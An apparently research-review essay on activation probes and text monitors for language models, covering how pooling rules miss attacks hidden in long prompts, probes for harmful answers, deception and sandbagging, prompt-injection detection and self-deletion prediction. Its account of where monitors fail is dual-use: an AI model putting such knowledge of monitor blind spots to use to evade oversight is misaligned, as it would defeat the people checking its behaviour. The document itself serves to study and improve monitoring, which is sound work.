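The results fit the arithmetic well. The mean and attention probes work on short prompts but miss nearly all the attacks in long ones. One sentence in the paper describes the attention probe's problem on long prompts as false alarms, but its results show missed attacks. The probes that use maxima catch the attacks but raise more false alarms. Each of these probes learns several scoring directions, takes the maximum along each and adds up the maxima. The maxima all rise with prompt length, so twenty will usually add more to the total than ten, which may be why the version with twenty directions is so much worse.

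For deployment-style tests, Kramár and colleagues selected the probe in the last row. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and then takes the highest average. The toy example helps explain why this works. In a million tokens of pure noise, the highest single score is about 4.9. In a harmful passage of 20 tokens that each score 3 higher than usual, the highest is also about 4.9, so the maximum barely separates the two texts. Averaging 10 tokens cuts the noise by a factor of √10, so the highest noise window scores only about 1.4, or slightly more if the windows overlap. A window inside the harmful passage averages about 3. The method needs the signal to occupy consecutive tokens, since a single token scoring 3 higher raises its window's average by only 0.3.

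The moving average is a weaker version of the same idea. It updates a running score by

E(t) = α s(t) + (1 − α) E(t − 1)

and Kramár and colleagues used α = 0.5. With independent scores, that reduces noise only as much as a mean of three tokens would, which could explain why this probe raised more false alarms than the one with 10-token windows.

Attention pooling can handle long prompts. When Kramár and colleagues included them in training, the attention probe did about as well as the windowed one, but training took 22 times as much compute. Attention pooling was also among the best methods in their tests on 12 public datasets where training and test texts came from the same source. The windows are therefore mainly useful when the monitor will see much longer texts than its training set contains.

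These results may not apply directly to reasoning traces. A request hidden among code repositories is an extreme case of a short signal in a long text. In a reasoning trace, signs of harm or error could extend over many steps, and few traces are close to a million tokens long.

### Monitors that read as the model writes

A monitor that stops the model the first time a score crosses the threshold is in effect using a cumulative maximum, even if each score is itself an average. Every new token is another chance for a false alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a separate language model that screens output in this way. The researchers trained it with a loss based on the cumulative maximum because the system can't take back a decision to stop. But that loss gives a training signal only to the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable, so they blended it with a loss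 that treats each token separately.

Anthropic's later system uses a linear probe on the protected model's hidden states. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), training averages the probe's scores over windows of 16 tokens because a single token with a spuriously high score could otherwise flag a whole conversation. The live monitor uses a moving average instead, which needs to store only one number.

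The training loss also gives more weight to positions where the probe predicts harm. Each label applies to a whole conversation, so an ordinary loss would penalize the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a conversation that later turns harmful. The weighting nearly removes this penalty. Each change alone reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both reduced it the most.

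In a month of live traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier for a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The tests of the probe itself used conversations of at most 20,000 tokens, so they don't measure its performance on much longer ones.

### Mean pooling on reasoning traces

Chrabąszcz and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of pooling rules on reasoning traces, using probes for harmful answers. Their conclusion about mean pooling has changed completely since the first version of the paper. In that version's abstract, they reported that both mean and last-token pooling fell to near-random performance, and they called maximum pooling essential.

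| Pooling rule | AUROC in the earlier version, four models | Average AUROC in the current version, seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.84 to 0.97 | 0.925 |
| Mean | 0.32 to 0.64 | 0.913 |
| Last token | 0.49 to 0.64 | 0.720 |

The earlier collapse came from rounding. The mean and last-token probes compute a score for each class and compare the two. Chrabąszcz and colleagues explain that these scores are in the thousands but differ by around 1, and that the original evaluation stored them in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. Between 1,024 and 2,048, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 8 apart, so class scores of 1,501.2 and 1,502.5 both become 1,504. The current version uses a more precise format. The error did not affect the maximum-pooled probe, which is a different kind of classifier.

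The earlier version contained a hint of the problem. It reported that mean-pooled scores oscillated rapidly from token to token, and gave this as a reason to prefer the maximum. But a running mean can't change much late in a text. Token t moves it by only

(s(t) − previous mean) / t

so at token 600, a score 3 above the mean moves it by 0.005. Rounding can turn such a small change into a jump of 8. In the current version, mean-pooled scores are stable and only the last-token scores fluctuate.

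The earlier version also suggested that mean pooling failed because most tokens in a trace are unrelated to harm and dilute the signal. Dilution does happen, but given the corrected scores, it can explain little here. The middle half of these safety traces ran from 448 to 719 tokens, and at 600 tokens, mean pooling in the toy example still has an AUROC of 0.96. Traces of 10,000 tokens would be a much harder test.

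The remaining difference of 0.012 between maximum and mean pooling is weak evidence for either rule, because the maximum-pooled probe uses neural networks with tens of millions of parameters in total, while the mean-pooled probe fits a simple statistical classifier at each layer. Comparing maximum with attention pooling is cleaner because only the pooling rule changed. On WildGuardMix, their AUROCs were within 0.005 of each other for three of four models. For the fourth, Qwen3-14B, attention pooling lowered AUROC from 0.959 to 0.919 on WildGuardMix and from 0.725 to 0.471 on the Aegis dataset. That probe had the lowest validation loss of the four attention probes, so the usual check of validation loss during training did not reveal the problem.

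### Why the last token did worse

The mean and last-token probes are the same type of classifier, so the classifier can't explain the large gap between them. Part of the gap probably comes from the training data. In the template-based version, the researchers place a conversation from an existing dataset inside a fixed text that warns the content may be harmful and ends with the unfinished sentence "The above content is". The model is therefore about to judge the content at the last token in training, whereas the last token in the test is the end of a reasoning trace, where the model is about to write its answer.

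A last-token probe is therefore trained at one kind of probe site and applied at another. When the training data came from the model's own traces, the sites matched, and average AUROC for last-token pooling rose from about 0.71 to about 0.86. A mismatch affects mean pooling less because the final token is only one of the hundreds being averaged.

The change of site may not account for the whole increase, because the labels and the text change too. Template-based examples keep the original dataset's labels, while the labels for the model's own traces reflect what the model did. The text changes from conversations written by other people or models to the model's own output. Training on hidden states from the middle of the template-based examples, or adding the same unfinished sentence to the test traces, would help isolate the effect of the site.

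### Does matching performance rule out format?

With maximum pooling, template-based training works nearly as well as training on the model's own traces. For Qwen3-14B, AUROC is 0.959 with templates and 0.971 with the model's own traces. The earlier version of the paper took this as a sign that the probes had learned a general concept of harmfulness rather than overfitted to a conversational format.

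This conclusion is too strong. The fixed text around the prompts is the same in harmful and harmless examples, so it could not have helped the probe separate them. Good performance without that text shows that the probe doesn't need it. But the prompts in both kinds of training data and in the test still come from WildGuardMix. If its harmful prompts differ from its harmless ones in length, layout or style, both probes can use the difference.

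A different dataset is a better test. The table shows the AUROC of template-trained probes with maximum pooling on WildGuardMix and Aegis. The last column is for another classifier, which uses the whole sequence of running scores instead of only the final one.

| Model | WildGuardMix | Aegis | Aegis, using the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.960 | 0.875 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.945 | 0.789 | 0.803 |
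| Qwen3-14B | 0.959 | 0.726 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.956 | 0.720 | 0.786 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.928 | 0.734 | 0.816 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.862 | 0.307 | 0.802 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.817 | 0.462 | 0.835 |

Every probe does worse on Aegis, and both Gemma probes fall below chance. A probe that had learned only a general concept of harmfulness shouldn't rank harmless cases above harmful ones. A confound that reverses between the datasets, as in the worked example with C and Z, could explain the below-chance results. But the drop doesn't show that format is the confound, because the datasets also differ in subject and in what counts as harmful.

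The results in the last column suggest that the readout is part of the problem. The additional classifier uses 55 features, such as the average score in each third of the trace and the size of the jump where the reasoning begins. Although it was trained on WildGuardMix sequences and not on Aegis, it raises Gemma-4-12B's result on Aegis from 0.307 to 0.802. The scores along the trace therefore contain useful information even when the final value ranks the cases backwards.

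A classifier that uses the whole sequence is not always better than the final score alone. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried 112 combinations of model, training set and test set. Where the final score had an AUROC below 0.70, the classifier added 0.217 on average. Where the final score's AUROC was 0.80 or higher, the average gain was zero, with 17 significant improvements and 14 significant losses. For predicting mathematical errors on a new dataset, the classifier did not improve on the final score for any of the five Qwen and Llama models. An earlier draft reported gains on this task, but it trained and tested the classifier on the same datasets by cross-validation and reported only the best of three classifiers.

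### Reading a percentage of the trace

The features may also reveal how long the trace is. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested how much of a trace the classifier needs. For mathematics, average AUROC was 0.857 with the first 5% of the trace and 0.777 with the first 50 tokens. They conclude that the useful signal is in long traces, and that a monitor should read a fraction of the expected trace rather than a fixed number of tokens.

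Trace length could explain the same result. Mathematics traces have length quartiles of 415, 799 and 2,572 tokens, so the first 5% contains about 21, 40 or 129 tokens at these lengths. The number of tokens in a 5% sample therefore reveals the length of the full trace, while a fixed sample of 50 tokens does not. Longer traces are wrong more often in many datasets, so some of the higher score may come from length alone.

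The researchers considered whether trace length might explain the difference and rejected this for two reasons. They had removed the token count from the features, and the probe's final score, used alone, also did worse with a fixed number of tokens. But other features still depend on length, including the total number of peaks in the scores and the average rise per token. The final score also comes from a cumulative maximum, which tends to be larger when there are more tokens. Testing a predictor that uses only trace length on the same traces would show how much of the difference length explains.

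### One answer template, two opposite effects

Pooling can also change the effect of a prompt or answer format. A 2026 experiment tested deception probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model without a separate reasoning trace. The training set contained 287 role-playing responses written as free-form dialogue. The test set contained 912 responses to multiple-choice questions, including some examples of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. All the responses came from an existing collection, so the model being probed had not written them.

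The experimenter trained one probe on the average hidden state of the whole response and another on the average of its last four tokens. The experimenter then tested both on the original responses, and again after replacing each response with a short fixed sentence that gave the same answer.

| Pooling | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
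| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

Making the format uniform improved the probe that pooled over the whole response and harmed the probe that used only the last four tokens. The two changes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448), and still differed by 0.395 after the experimenter corrected an error in how the training responses began. Someone who had tested only one of these probes might have concluded that a uniform format helps or that it harms, depending on which one they tested.

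The changes cannot be attributed to format alone, because the fixed sentence also removes the reasoning on which the original response's label was based and makes all the responses about the same length. Little remains in the response to show whether the answer was deceptive. Both probes score below 0.5 on the fixed version, so neither detects deception reliably there.

The test set combines questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and the source alone predicts deception with an AUROC of 0.946. A probe that picks up the subject of a question could therefore get a very high or very low score without detecting deception. The opposite changes also appeared within each source, which suggests that the source doesn't explain them entirely. But this check is weak because MMLU supplied only 21 deceptive examples and WMDP only 29 honest ones.

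The effect may also depend on the model. In earlier tests on Gemma-2-9B, the fixed sentence hardly changed the result under whole-response pooling. Removing only the formatting tags did little to improve whole-response scores in those tests, so the tags probably don't explain the low score of 0.221. To separate the remaining explanations, an experiment would have to change only the layout of the responses, then only their length, and apply both pooling rules each time.

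## What probes on reasoning traces detect beyond the text

A probe can pass every check on position, length and template and still be redundant if a reader could make the same prediction from the text. The strongest claim for probes on reasoning traces is that hidden states contain information the model hasn't yet written. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 support this claim with high scores. Their usual weakness is that these scores may reflect the question, which the model processes before the trace begins and which often determines the answer by itself.

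### Answers the trace has not yet given

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its trace. The comparison used DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of four-option questions, MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science).

- An attention probe pools the hidden states so far and predicts which letter the model will choose.
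- Forced answering closes the trace early and takes the letter the model then considers most likely.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the question and the trace so far, and names the letter the model seems to be heading for or replies "N/A".

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA, all three started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call the early gap performative reasoning, because the model writes as if it were still working out an answer that it could already give. They measured how much faster one method's accuracy rises along the trace than another's:

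| Model and benchmark | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The benchmarks differ sharply for R1 but much less for gpt-oss-120b. The measure also does not capture any constant lead, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero.

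Position and length are minor confounds here, because neither gives much information about which of four letters the model will pick. The researchers also trained the probe on traces cut at random points and used the same layout for every prompt. When they retrained the probe on random labels, accuracy fell from 88% to 28%, about chance. That control is weak, because no probe can predict random labels better than chance for questions it hasn't seen.

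The most important missing baseline is a text reader that sees only the question. On MMLU, the probes of both models beat chance while the model was still reading the question. A text reader could probably do the same by answering the question itself. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly, they must agree on at least 80% of them, so a second model's answers would predict R1's quite well. But Boppana and colleagues told the monitor not to solve the question, to treat discussion of an option as neutral, and to reply "N/A" when in doubt. These rules are sensible for identifying when a trace indicates a final answer, but they make the monitor a poor test of how well the answer can be predicted from the text.

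The question alone can't explain a prediction that changes partway through a trace. On a question about Python, the probe switched from one option to another at step 38, when R1's trace mentioned a difference between Python 2 and Python 3. But a reader could see that switch in the text too, as in other cases where the probe clearly follows the trace. The probe's lead over the monitor is largest on items where the question alone may be enough to predict the answer.

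The probe's confidence is also only weakly related to visible changes of mind. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. These traces had about half as many moments of backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realization as the others (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045). Easy questions would produce both high confidence and little backtracking, so this doesn't show that the probe tracks the reasoning. Shifts in the probe's prediction within ten steps of such moments followed different patterns across models and benchmarks, and the patterns changed with the window size.

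Forced answering is better evidence that the early predictions reflect something real, because it involves no trained classifier. If R1 gives its eventual answer when someone cuts the trace at the start, it could already produce that answer, though it may not have settled on it.

The probe can also stop traces early and supply the answer itself. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by the company where most of the researchers work, gives these results:

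| Model and benchmark | Tokens saved | Accuracy, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The R1 figures are for a confidence threshold of 95%. The paper's abstract gives a higher saving on MMLU, up to 80%. A fixed early cut-off would also save many tokens on a benchmark where the model can often answer at once, and the researchers report no comparison with one. This makes the GPQA results more impressive, because R1 generated a third fewer tokens there without losing accuracy.

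### Predictions made before the trace begins

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, removed the trace from the probe's input. They asked five chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, none trained to reason at length, to think step by step about yes-or-no questions. A difference-of-means probe read the colon after "Let's think step by step", the last token before the reasoning, and predicted the answer the model gave afterwards.

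This design rules out several confounds. The probe always reads the same token after the same closing words, and there is no trace, so trace length can't affect the result. Cox and colleagues also randomised which answer appeared as option A and which as option B, and labelled each response by its meaning instead of its letter. The probe therefore gains nothing from a model's tendency to choose the first option.

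AUROC was at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and for judging whether an action is acceptable, 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Step-by-step reasoning generally helped most on logical deduction, so the models probably work out more of those answers in the trace.

The result for Qwen2.5-1.5B suggests that the probe does more than recognise the correct answer. With reasoning, this model answered only 67.2% of the anachronism questions correctly, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.988. If half the questions have the answer "yes", a perfect detector of the correct answer would score about 0.67 when the model's mistakes are split evenly between "yes" and "no", and about 0.80 when they are all "yes" or all "no". The probe must therefore predict many of the mistakes too, unless a large share of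 them were replies without a readable answer.

A text classifier trained on the same labels might also learn those mistakes. An anachronism is often a single word, such as "iPhone" in a sentence about the Second World War. Cox and colleagues report no such baseline, so their probes show that the answer is predictable before the trace, but not that predicting it requires hidden states.

They also added the probe's direction to the hidden states while the model wrote. This flipped more answers than adding a perpendicular vector of the same size. However, they also applied the edit to the final answer's tokens, and they acknowledge that it may partly push the model towards a particular answer word.

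The results were weaker in the one reasoning model they tested, gpt-oss-20b. AUROC was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect. They suspect that reasoning models settle more of their answers during the trace.

The choice of label may also explain why a single-token linear probe worked so well here but reached only 32% in R1, where Boppana and colleagues had it predict the answer letter. One direction can represent "implausible" because the word means much the same thing from one question to the next, whereas the letter B stands for a different answer each time.

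### Predicting unsafe answers from the trace

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) predicts whether five reasoning models will respond to each harmful request with a refusal or an unsafe answer. Three are s1.1 models, trained on 1,000 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, and two are distilled versions of R1.

The researchers cut each trace after every sentence and had the model answer from that point, so each partial trace has its own label. The probe uses the last layer's hidden state at the final token of the latest sentence, with no pooling across tokens. It reduces that state to 50 numbers and applies logistic regression. The text monitors included GPT-4.1-nano, a fine-tuned ModernBERT classifier, and classifiers that detect harmful text.

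The table shows results for traces of 500 tokens on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests. F1 combines two shares at a single threshold: the share of refusals that a method finds and the share of its predicted refusals that are correct. PR-AUC summarises the trade-off between these two shares over all thresholds.

| Model | F1, probe | F1, best text monitor | PR-AUC, probe | PR-AUC, best text monitor |
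|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe has the best F1 for every model, and for s1.1-7B it also does best on two other benchmarks. But its PR-AUC is clearly best for only two of the five models, and for R1-Distill-Llama-8B a text classifier does better, so part of the probe's lead in F1 may come from a better threshold. Most of the text monitors were also at a disadvantage because they had not learned from the models' own refusals. The harmful-text classifiers, for example, detect harm in the trace, but a trace can discuss harm at length before the model refuses.

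In a smaller test with 100 training and 60 test examples, the probe also beat computer science graduate students. Students who had studied the labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. Interviews suggested that the students who studied them had picked up surface cues, such as trace length and transition words. Length was therefore probably an unreliable cue in this data, but a length-only baseline would show whether it was.

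Parts of the design guard against confounds. Every request is harmful, so the probe can't succeed by separating harmful datasets from harmless ones, and the test requests don't appear in training. In both training and testing, the probe nearly always reads the end of a sentence. That may be why it works with a single token, even though the last-token probes of Chrabąszcz and colleagues did poorly.

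The partial traces vary in length, so position could help the probe if models refuse more often after a short trace than after a long one. Chan and colleagues don't report a position-only baseline or a comparison within the same part of the trace like the one Jeong and colleagues made.

For s1.1-7B, a probe trained on complete traces reached an F1 of about 50 when given none of the trace, which is close to a question-only baseline. It reached 75 to 80 when given the whole trace, while random guessing gives 27. Nearly half of the improvement over guessing was therefore available from the request alone, even though the probe was trained for a different position. The rest came with the trace, which is reasonable evidence that the probe uses information beyond the request.

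### Nine tasks and a word-count classifier

Text monitors are usually large models that follow instructions, while probes learn from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples. A probe can therefore outperform a text monitor because of the labels rather than the hidden states. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues help separate these explanations in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* by including a text classifier that also learns from labels. It uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in a trace and gives more weight to the rarer ones.

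They compared it with linear probes, attention probes, and probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. They also compared it with GPT-5.2 as a prompted monitor, which in some versions saw a few labelled examples. The main score is the share of positive cases caught times the share of negative cases correctly cleared, so a coin flip would score 0.25.

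All the tasks except self-deletion use Qwen3-32B with its reasoning trace. Self-deletion uses conversations with Gemma 3 27B, which has no separate trace. In these conversations, a user keeps telling Gemma that its answers are wrong, and Gemma can delete itself with a command. The table leaves out the ninth task, choosing which sentences to keep in a summary of the reasoning.

| Task | Best methods, familiar kind of data | Best methods, new kind of data |
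|---|---|---|
| Will the model stop reasoning within 100 tokens? | Probes and word counts | Probes and word counts |
| Will Gemma delete itself in its next reply? | Linear and autoencoder probes | Linear and autoencoder probes |
| Will this trace raise or lower the confidence the model later reports? | Probes and word counts, at most 0.48 | All near chance |
| Did the user's opinion sway the answer? | Monitor (0.825), linear probe (0.809) | Word counts held up best |
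| Did a professor's hint sway the answer? | Monitors (0.77) | Attention probe (0.67) |
| Is this answer unusual for the model? | Monitors, moderately above chance | All near chance |
| Is this trace unusually long for the question? | Monitors, with the attention probe close | Monitors, with the attention probe close |
| How undecided is the model at this point? | Attention probe (explains 42% of the variance) | All worse than guessing the average |

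Across the seven main tasks, word counts and attention probes had the best typical scores on new kinds of data. The strong results for word counts weaken the claim that probes detect information beyond the text. On the first task, every monitor performed worse than chance on new data because it nearly always predicted that the model was about to stop. A simple word counter did well on the same task, so GPT-5.2 evidently missed a signal in the words. Subhnil and colleagues found only a small gap between their probe and a text classifier, which also suggests that the text contains much of what the probe detects.

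The precautions against shortcuts are more thorough than in most studies. Ivanova and colleagues took these steps, mostly in the validation and test sets:

- For the stopping task, they balanced positive and negative cases within each 500-token range of length, and within each question.
- For self-deletion, they matched cases on the number of turns and the length of Gemma's last message.
- For unusually long traces, they paired long and short examples of similar absolute length, which left an average difference of about 2.4%.
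- For the professor's hint, they always made the hint correct. In an earlier version with wrong hints, monitors reached an AUROC above 0.96, often just by checking whether the answer was right.
- For several labels, they sampled the model 30 to 50 times from the same point instead of relying on one run.

In the first two tasks, a probe can still learn length from the training data, but length helps it little on the test. Its success on the stopping task therefore can't come from length or from recognising the question. This is one of the best-controlled positive results for probes on reasoning traces, although the test has only 58 cases and the text also contains the signal.

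The two tasks about outside influence have weaker controls. The researchers chose questions where an opinion or hint often changed the model's answer, and contrasted them with questions where it rarely did. Each question supplies examples of only one class, so a method can succeed by recognising questions on which the model is unsure. Ivanova and colleagues tested this on the user-opinion task with a baseline that uses only how undecided the model was during the trace. The baseline reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the new dataset, competitive with their best methods.

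A few results suggest that probes detect information beyond the text. On the professor's hint with new data, the attention probe scored 0.67, compared with 0.40 for word counts and 0.46 for the monitor without examples, though that dataset contains only 20 questions. On familiar data, the attention probe explained 42% of the variance in how undecided the model was, compared with 25% for the best text method. The self-deletion result is less convincing than it looks, because the monitors that gave a confidence score had an AUROC similar to that of the probes. Those monitors ranked the cases about as well but had poorly chosen thresholds.

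### Moving a hidden state instead of reading it

Patching can test whether the model uses what a probe finds, which the probe's accuracy can't show. The researcher copies a hidden state from one run into another, leaves everything else unchanged and lets the model continue. Any change in the output is an effect of the copied state. Patching doesn't require training a classifier, so the result can't come from a shortcut in the training labels.

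Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, patched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on school-level arithmetic problems. Both are chat models without training in long reasoning. Each model solved every problem once step by step and once under an instruction to give only the answer. The researchers then took the hidden state of one token in the written reasoning and put it in place of the last prompt token's hidden state in the direct-answer run, at the same layer l:

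h_direct(l, last prompt token) ← h_trace(l, i)

Llama answered 84.6% of the problems correctly when it worked step by step and 8.7% when it answered directly. With patching, the researchers could recover the correct answer to 99.5% of the problems, including nearly all those that Llama had got wrong step by step. For Qwen, they could recover 99.7%.

These figures count a problem as recovered if at least one patch works. Llama's reasoning averages about 180 tokens, and the researchers patched 16 or so layers, which makes nearly 3,000 attempts per problem. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 99.7% of problems. The success rate of individual patches is much more informative. For Llama, it was 18 to 33%, depending on the layer, well above the 8.7% for direct answers.

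A control with random vectors shows that the copied content matters. When the researchers replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same size, only 20.7% still gave the correct answer. But a hidden state carries many things at once, including its position, the next word and the habit of writing out steps. The outputs suggest which of these matters most:

| What Llama wrote after the patch | Share of patches that gave the correct answer |
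|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| One abbreviated step | 36.6% |
| Only an answer | 10.8% |

Patching helped little when the model gave only an answer. Most successful patches seem to have made the model restart its written reasoning and solve the problem again. States from the first quarter of the reasoning also worked best (33.6%, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter), although the model had usually not reached the answer by then. When the model gave only an answer, late states did better than early ones (15.3%, compared with 9.1%), so some late states may hold the result.

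A stricter control would patch in hidden states from the reasoning on a different problem. If those worked nearly as well, the patch would mainly be cancelling the instruction not to show steps. Another control would leave the hidden states unchanged and start the reply with the word that followed the copied token, much as Kazei did with the opening words of a refusal.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the work to 25 tasks with the same two models. They labelled a hidden state "recovering" if patching it gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise, then trained linear probes to distinguish them on new questions. Average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. The earlier study's results are a reason for caution about these scores. In Llama, patches from verbs worked 42% of the time and patches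 from numbers in a calculation only 13%, so a classifier given only the type of word and its position would beat chance, at least in arithmetic. AUROC also compares states from easy questions with states from hard ones, so question difficulty may contribute to the scores.

They then built a direction for each question by averaging its recovering states and subtracting half the average of its failed states. They rotated the hidden state of the last prompt token to point in that direction before the model answered directly.

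| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Step by step | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, rotated to the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Direct answer, rotated to the average failed state | 9% | 16% |
| Direct answer, rotated to the task's average direction | 46% | 50% |

The rotated runs beat step-by-step reasoning with about a tenth of the tokens, but the researchers needed the correct answers to build the directions and tested each direction on the question it came from. If the correct answer is "yes", a state counts as recovering when it makes the model say "yes", so the average of such states may do little more than push the model towards that word. This would also explain why the average failed state does so badly, and why averaging over a task, which mixes "yes" and "no" questions, removes the benefit.

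Arithmetic is harder to explain this way. On the school-level problems, Llama wrote about 39 tokens after the rotation, usually a short calculation. The direction therefore seems to start a computation there, not only supply a result. But when Mehrafarin and Konstas tried to predict the direction from the direct-answer prompt alone, accuracy stayed at the level of ordinary direct answers. For now, finding the direction requires both the written reasoning and the correct answer.

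## Testing a probe and choosing where it reads

A probe's high score can come from the question, the trace's length, the prompt's format or a lucky choice of layer, and each possibility needs its own test. Most of these tests take little compute because they keep the trained probe fixed and change only the data.

### Splits and surface baselines

Hidden states from one trace resemble each other, so a random split of tokens puts near-copies of the training examples in the test set. Keeping all the data from one question on the same side of the split avoids this. Mehrafarin and Konstas, for example, divided each task's questions into five groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four.

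To test the effect of a looser split, Subhnil and colleagues retrained their main probe on data split by trace, so 97.6% of validation traces shared a problem with a training trace. For the 4B model, AUROC hardly changed (0.817, compared with 0.814). But the adjusted difference in miss rate between traces with a failing step and near misses rose from 3.7 to 8.5 percentage points, enough to pass the researchers' minimum of 8.

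Splitting the data by question can't remove a confound that runs through a whole dataset. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes on 29 public datasets to detect malicious prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, in a setting without reasoning traces. AUROC was 0.998 on held-out prompts from the same datasets. When they held out an entire dataset, it fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe.

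For a surface baseline, the researcher lists the features that might give the label away, trains the best available predictor on them, and decides in advance by how much the probe must beat it. The choice of predictor can change the result. Subhnil and colleagues required a margin of 0.05, and their probe missed it with both models against an ensemble of decision trees trained on text features. Against a logistic regression on the same features, which scored 0.755 and 0.738, the probe would have led by about 0.06 and 0.07 and passed with both models.

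A baseline that uses only position and text length can score nearly as well as a probe. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied six open models working as agents with reasoning switched on. The probes read the last token before the agent's reply and detected prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in something the agent reads, such as an email. In familiar applications, the probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. A baseline with seven numbers, four for position in the conversation and three for text lengths, scored 0.96 to 0.98.

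The probes' lead was small, but a comparison with better-matched cases showed that they had learned something about injections. Even a large lead would not rule out a confound missing from the list.

### Measuring what the hidden states add

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can understate what the hidden states contribute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text baseline catches 80 of 100 harmful requests and a probe catches only the other 20. The probe looks far worse, yet the two together catch everything. A better measure is the gain from adding the hidden state h to the surface features Z:

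gain = AUROC(h, Z) − AUROC(Z)

*Conditional probing* gives a standard procedure. It trains one probe on the baseline features joined to the hidden state, and another on the same features joined to a row of zeros. The difference in performance estimates the usable information that h adds:

I_V(h → Y | Z) = H_V(Y | Z) − H_V(Y | Z, h)

Including the word's identity in the baseline can change how the layers compare. In ELMo, an early language model, the plain difference suggested that part-of-speech information fell from 0.20 to 0.16 bits between the first and second layers. With the word's identity in the baseline, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20 bits, so the word itself supplied about half of the information that had seemed to be lost.

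The gain depends on how Z is given to the probe. If errors are common in both very short and very long traces, a linear probe can't use raw length to predict them, but h may contain a curved function of length that it can use. Information about length is then counted as a gain from the hidden state. Entering length as a set of bins avoids this. With few examples, the thousands of numbers in h can also cause overfitting and hide a real gain, so it is safer to add the probe's held-out score to Z instead of the full hidden state. When Subhnil and colleagues added their probe's score to the text features, AUROC rose by between 0.034 and 0.041.

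### Random labels and untrained models

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test of how much a probe can memorize. They gave every distinct word a random part of speech, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe on these labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

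| Probe of ELMo's first layer | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network is a tenth of a point more accurate on the real task and much better at memorizing. Choosing a layer by selectivity can also give a different result from choosing by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) but more selective (31.4).

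Pimentel and colleagues object that a lookup table with no learned weights can solve the random task for any word that appeared in the training data. The control score also depends on the model being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that the score dropped substantially when the probe read a randomly initialized model, so it partly measures how easily the hidden states reveal the word.

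The random labels must also be assigned to something that appears in both the training and test data. If each question gets its own random label and the data is split by question, every probe will score at chance. For a monitor, it would be more useful to assign random labels to prompt formats or source datasets. If the probe learns those labels as easily as the real ones, it could have used the format or source to predict the real ones. This adaptation is an inference from the original design.

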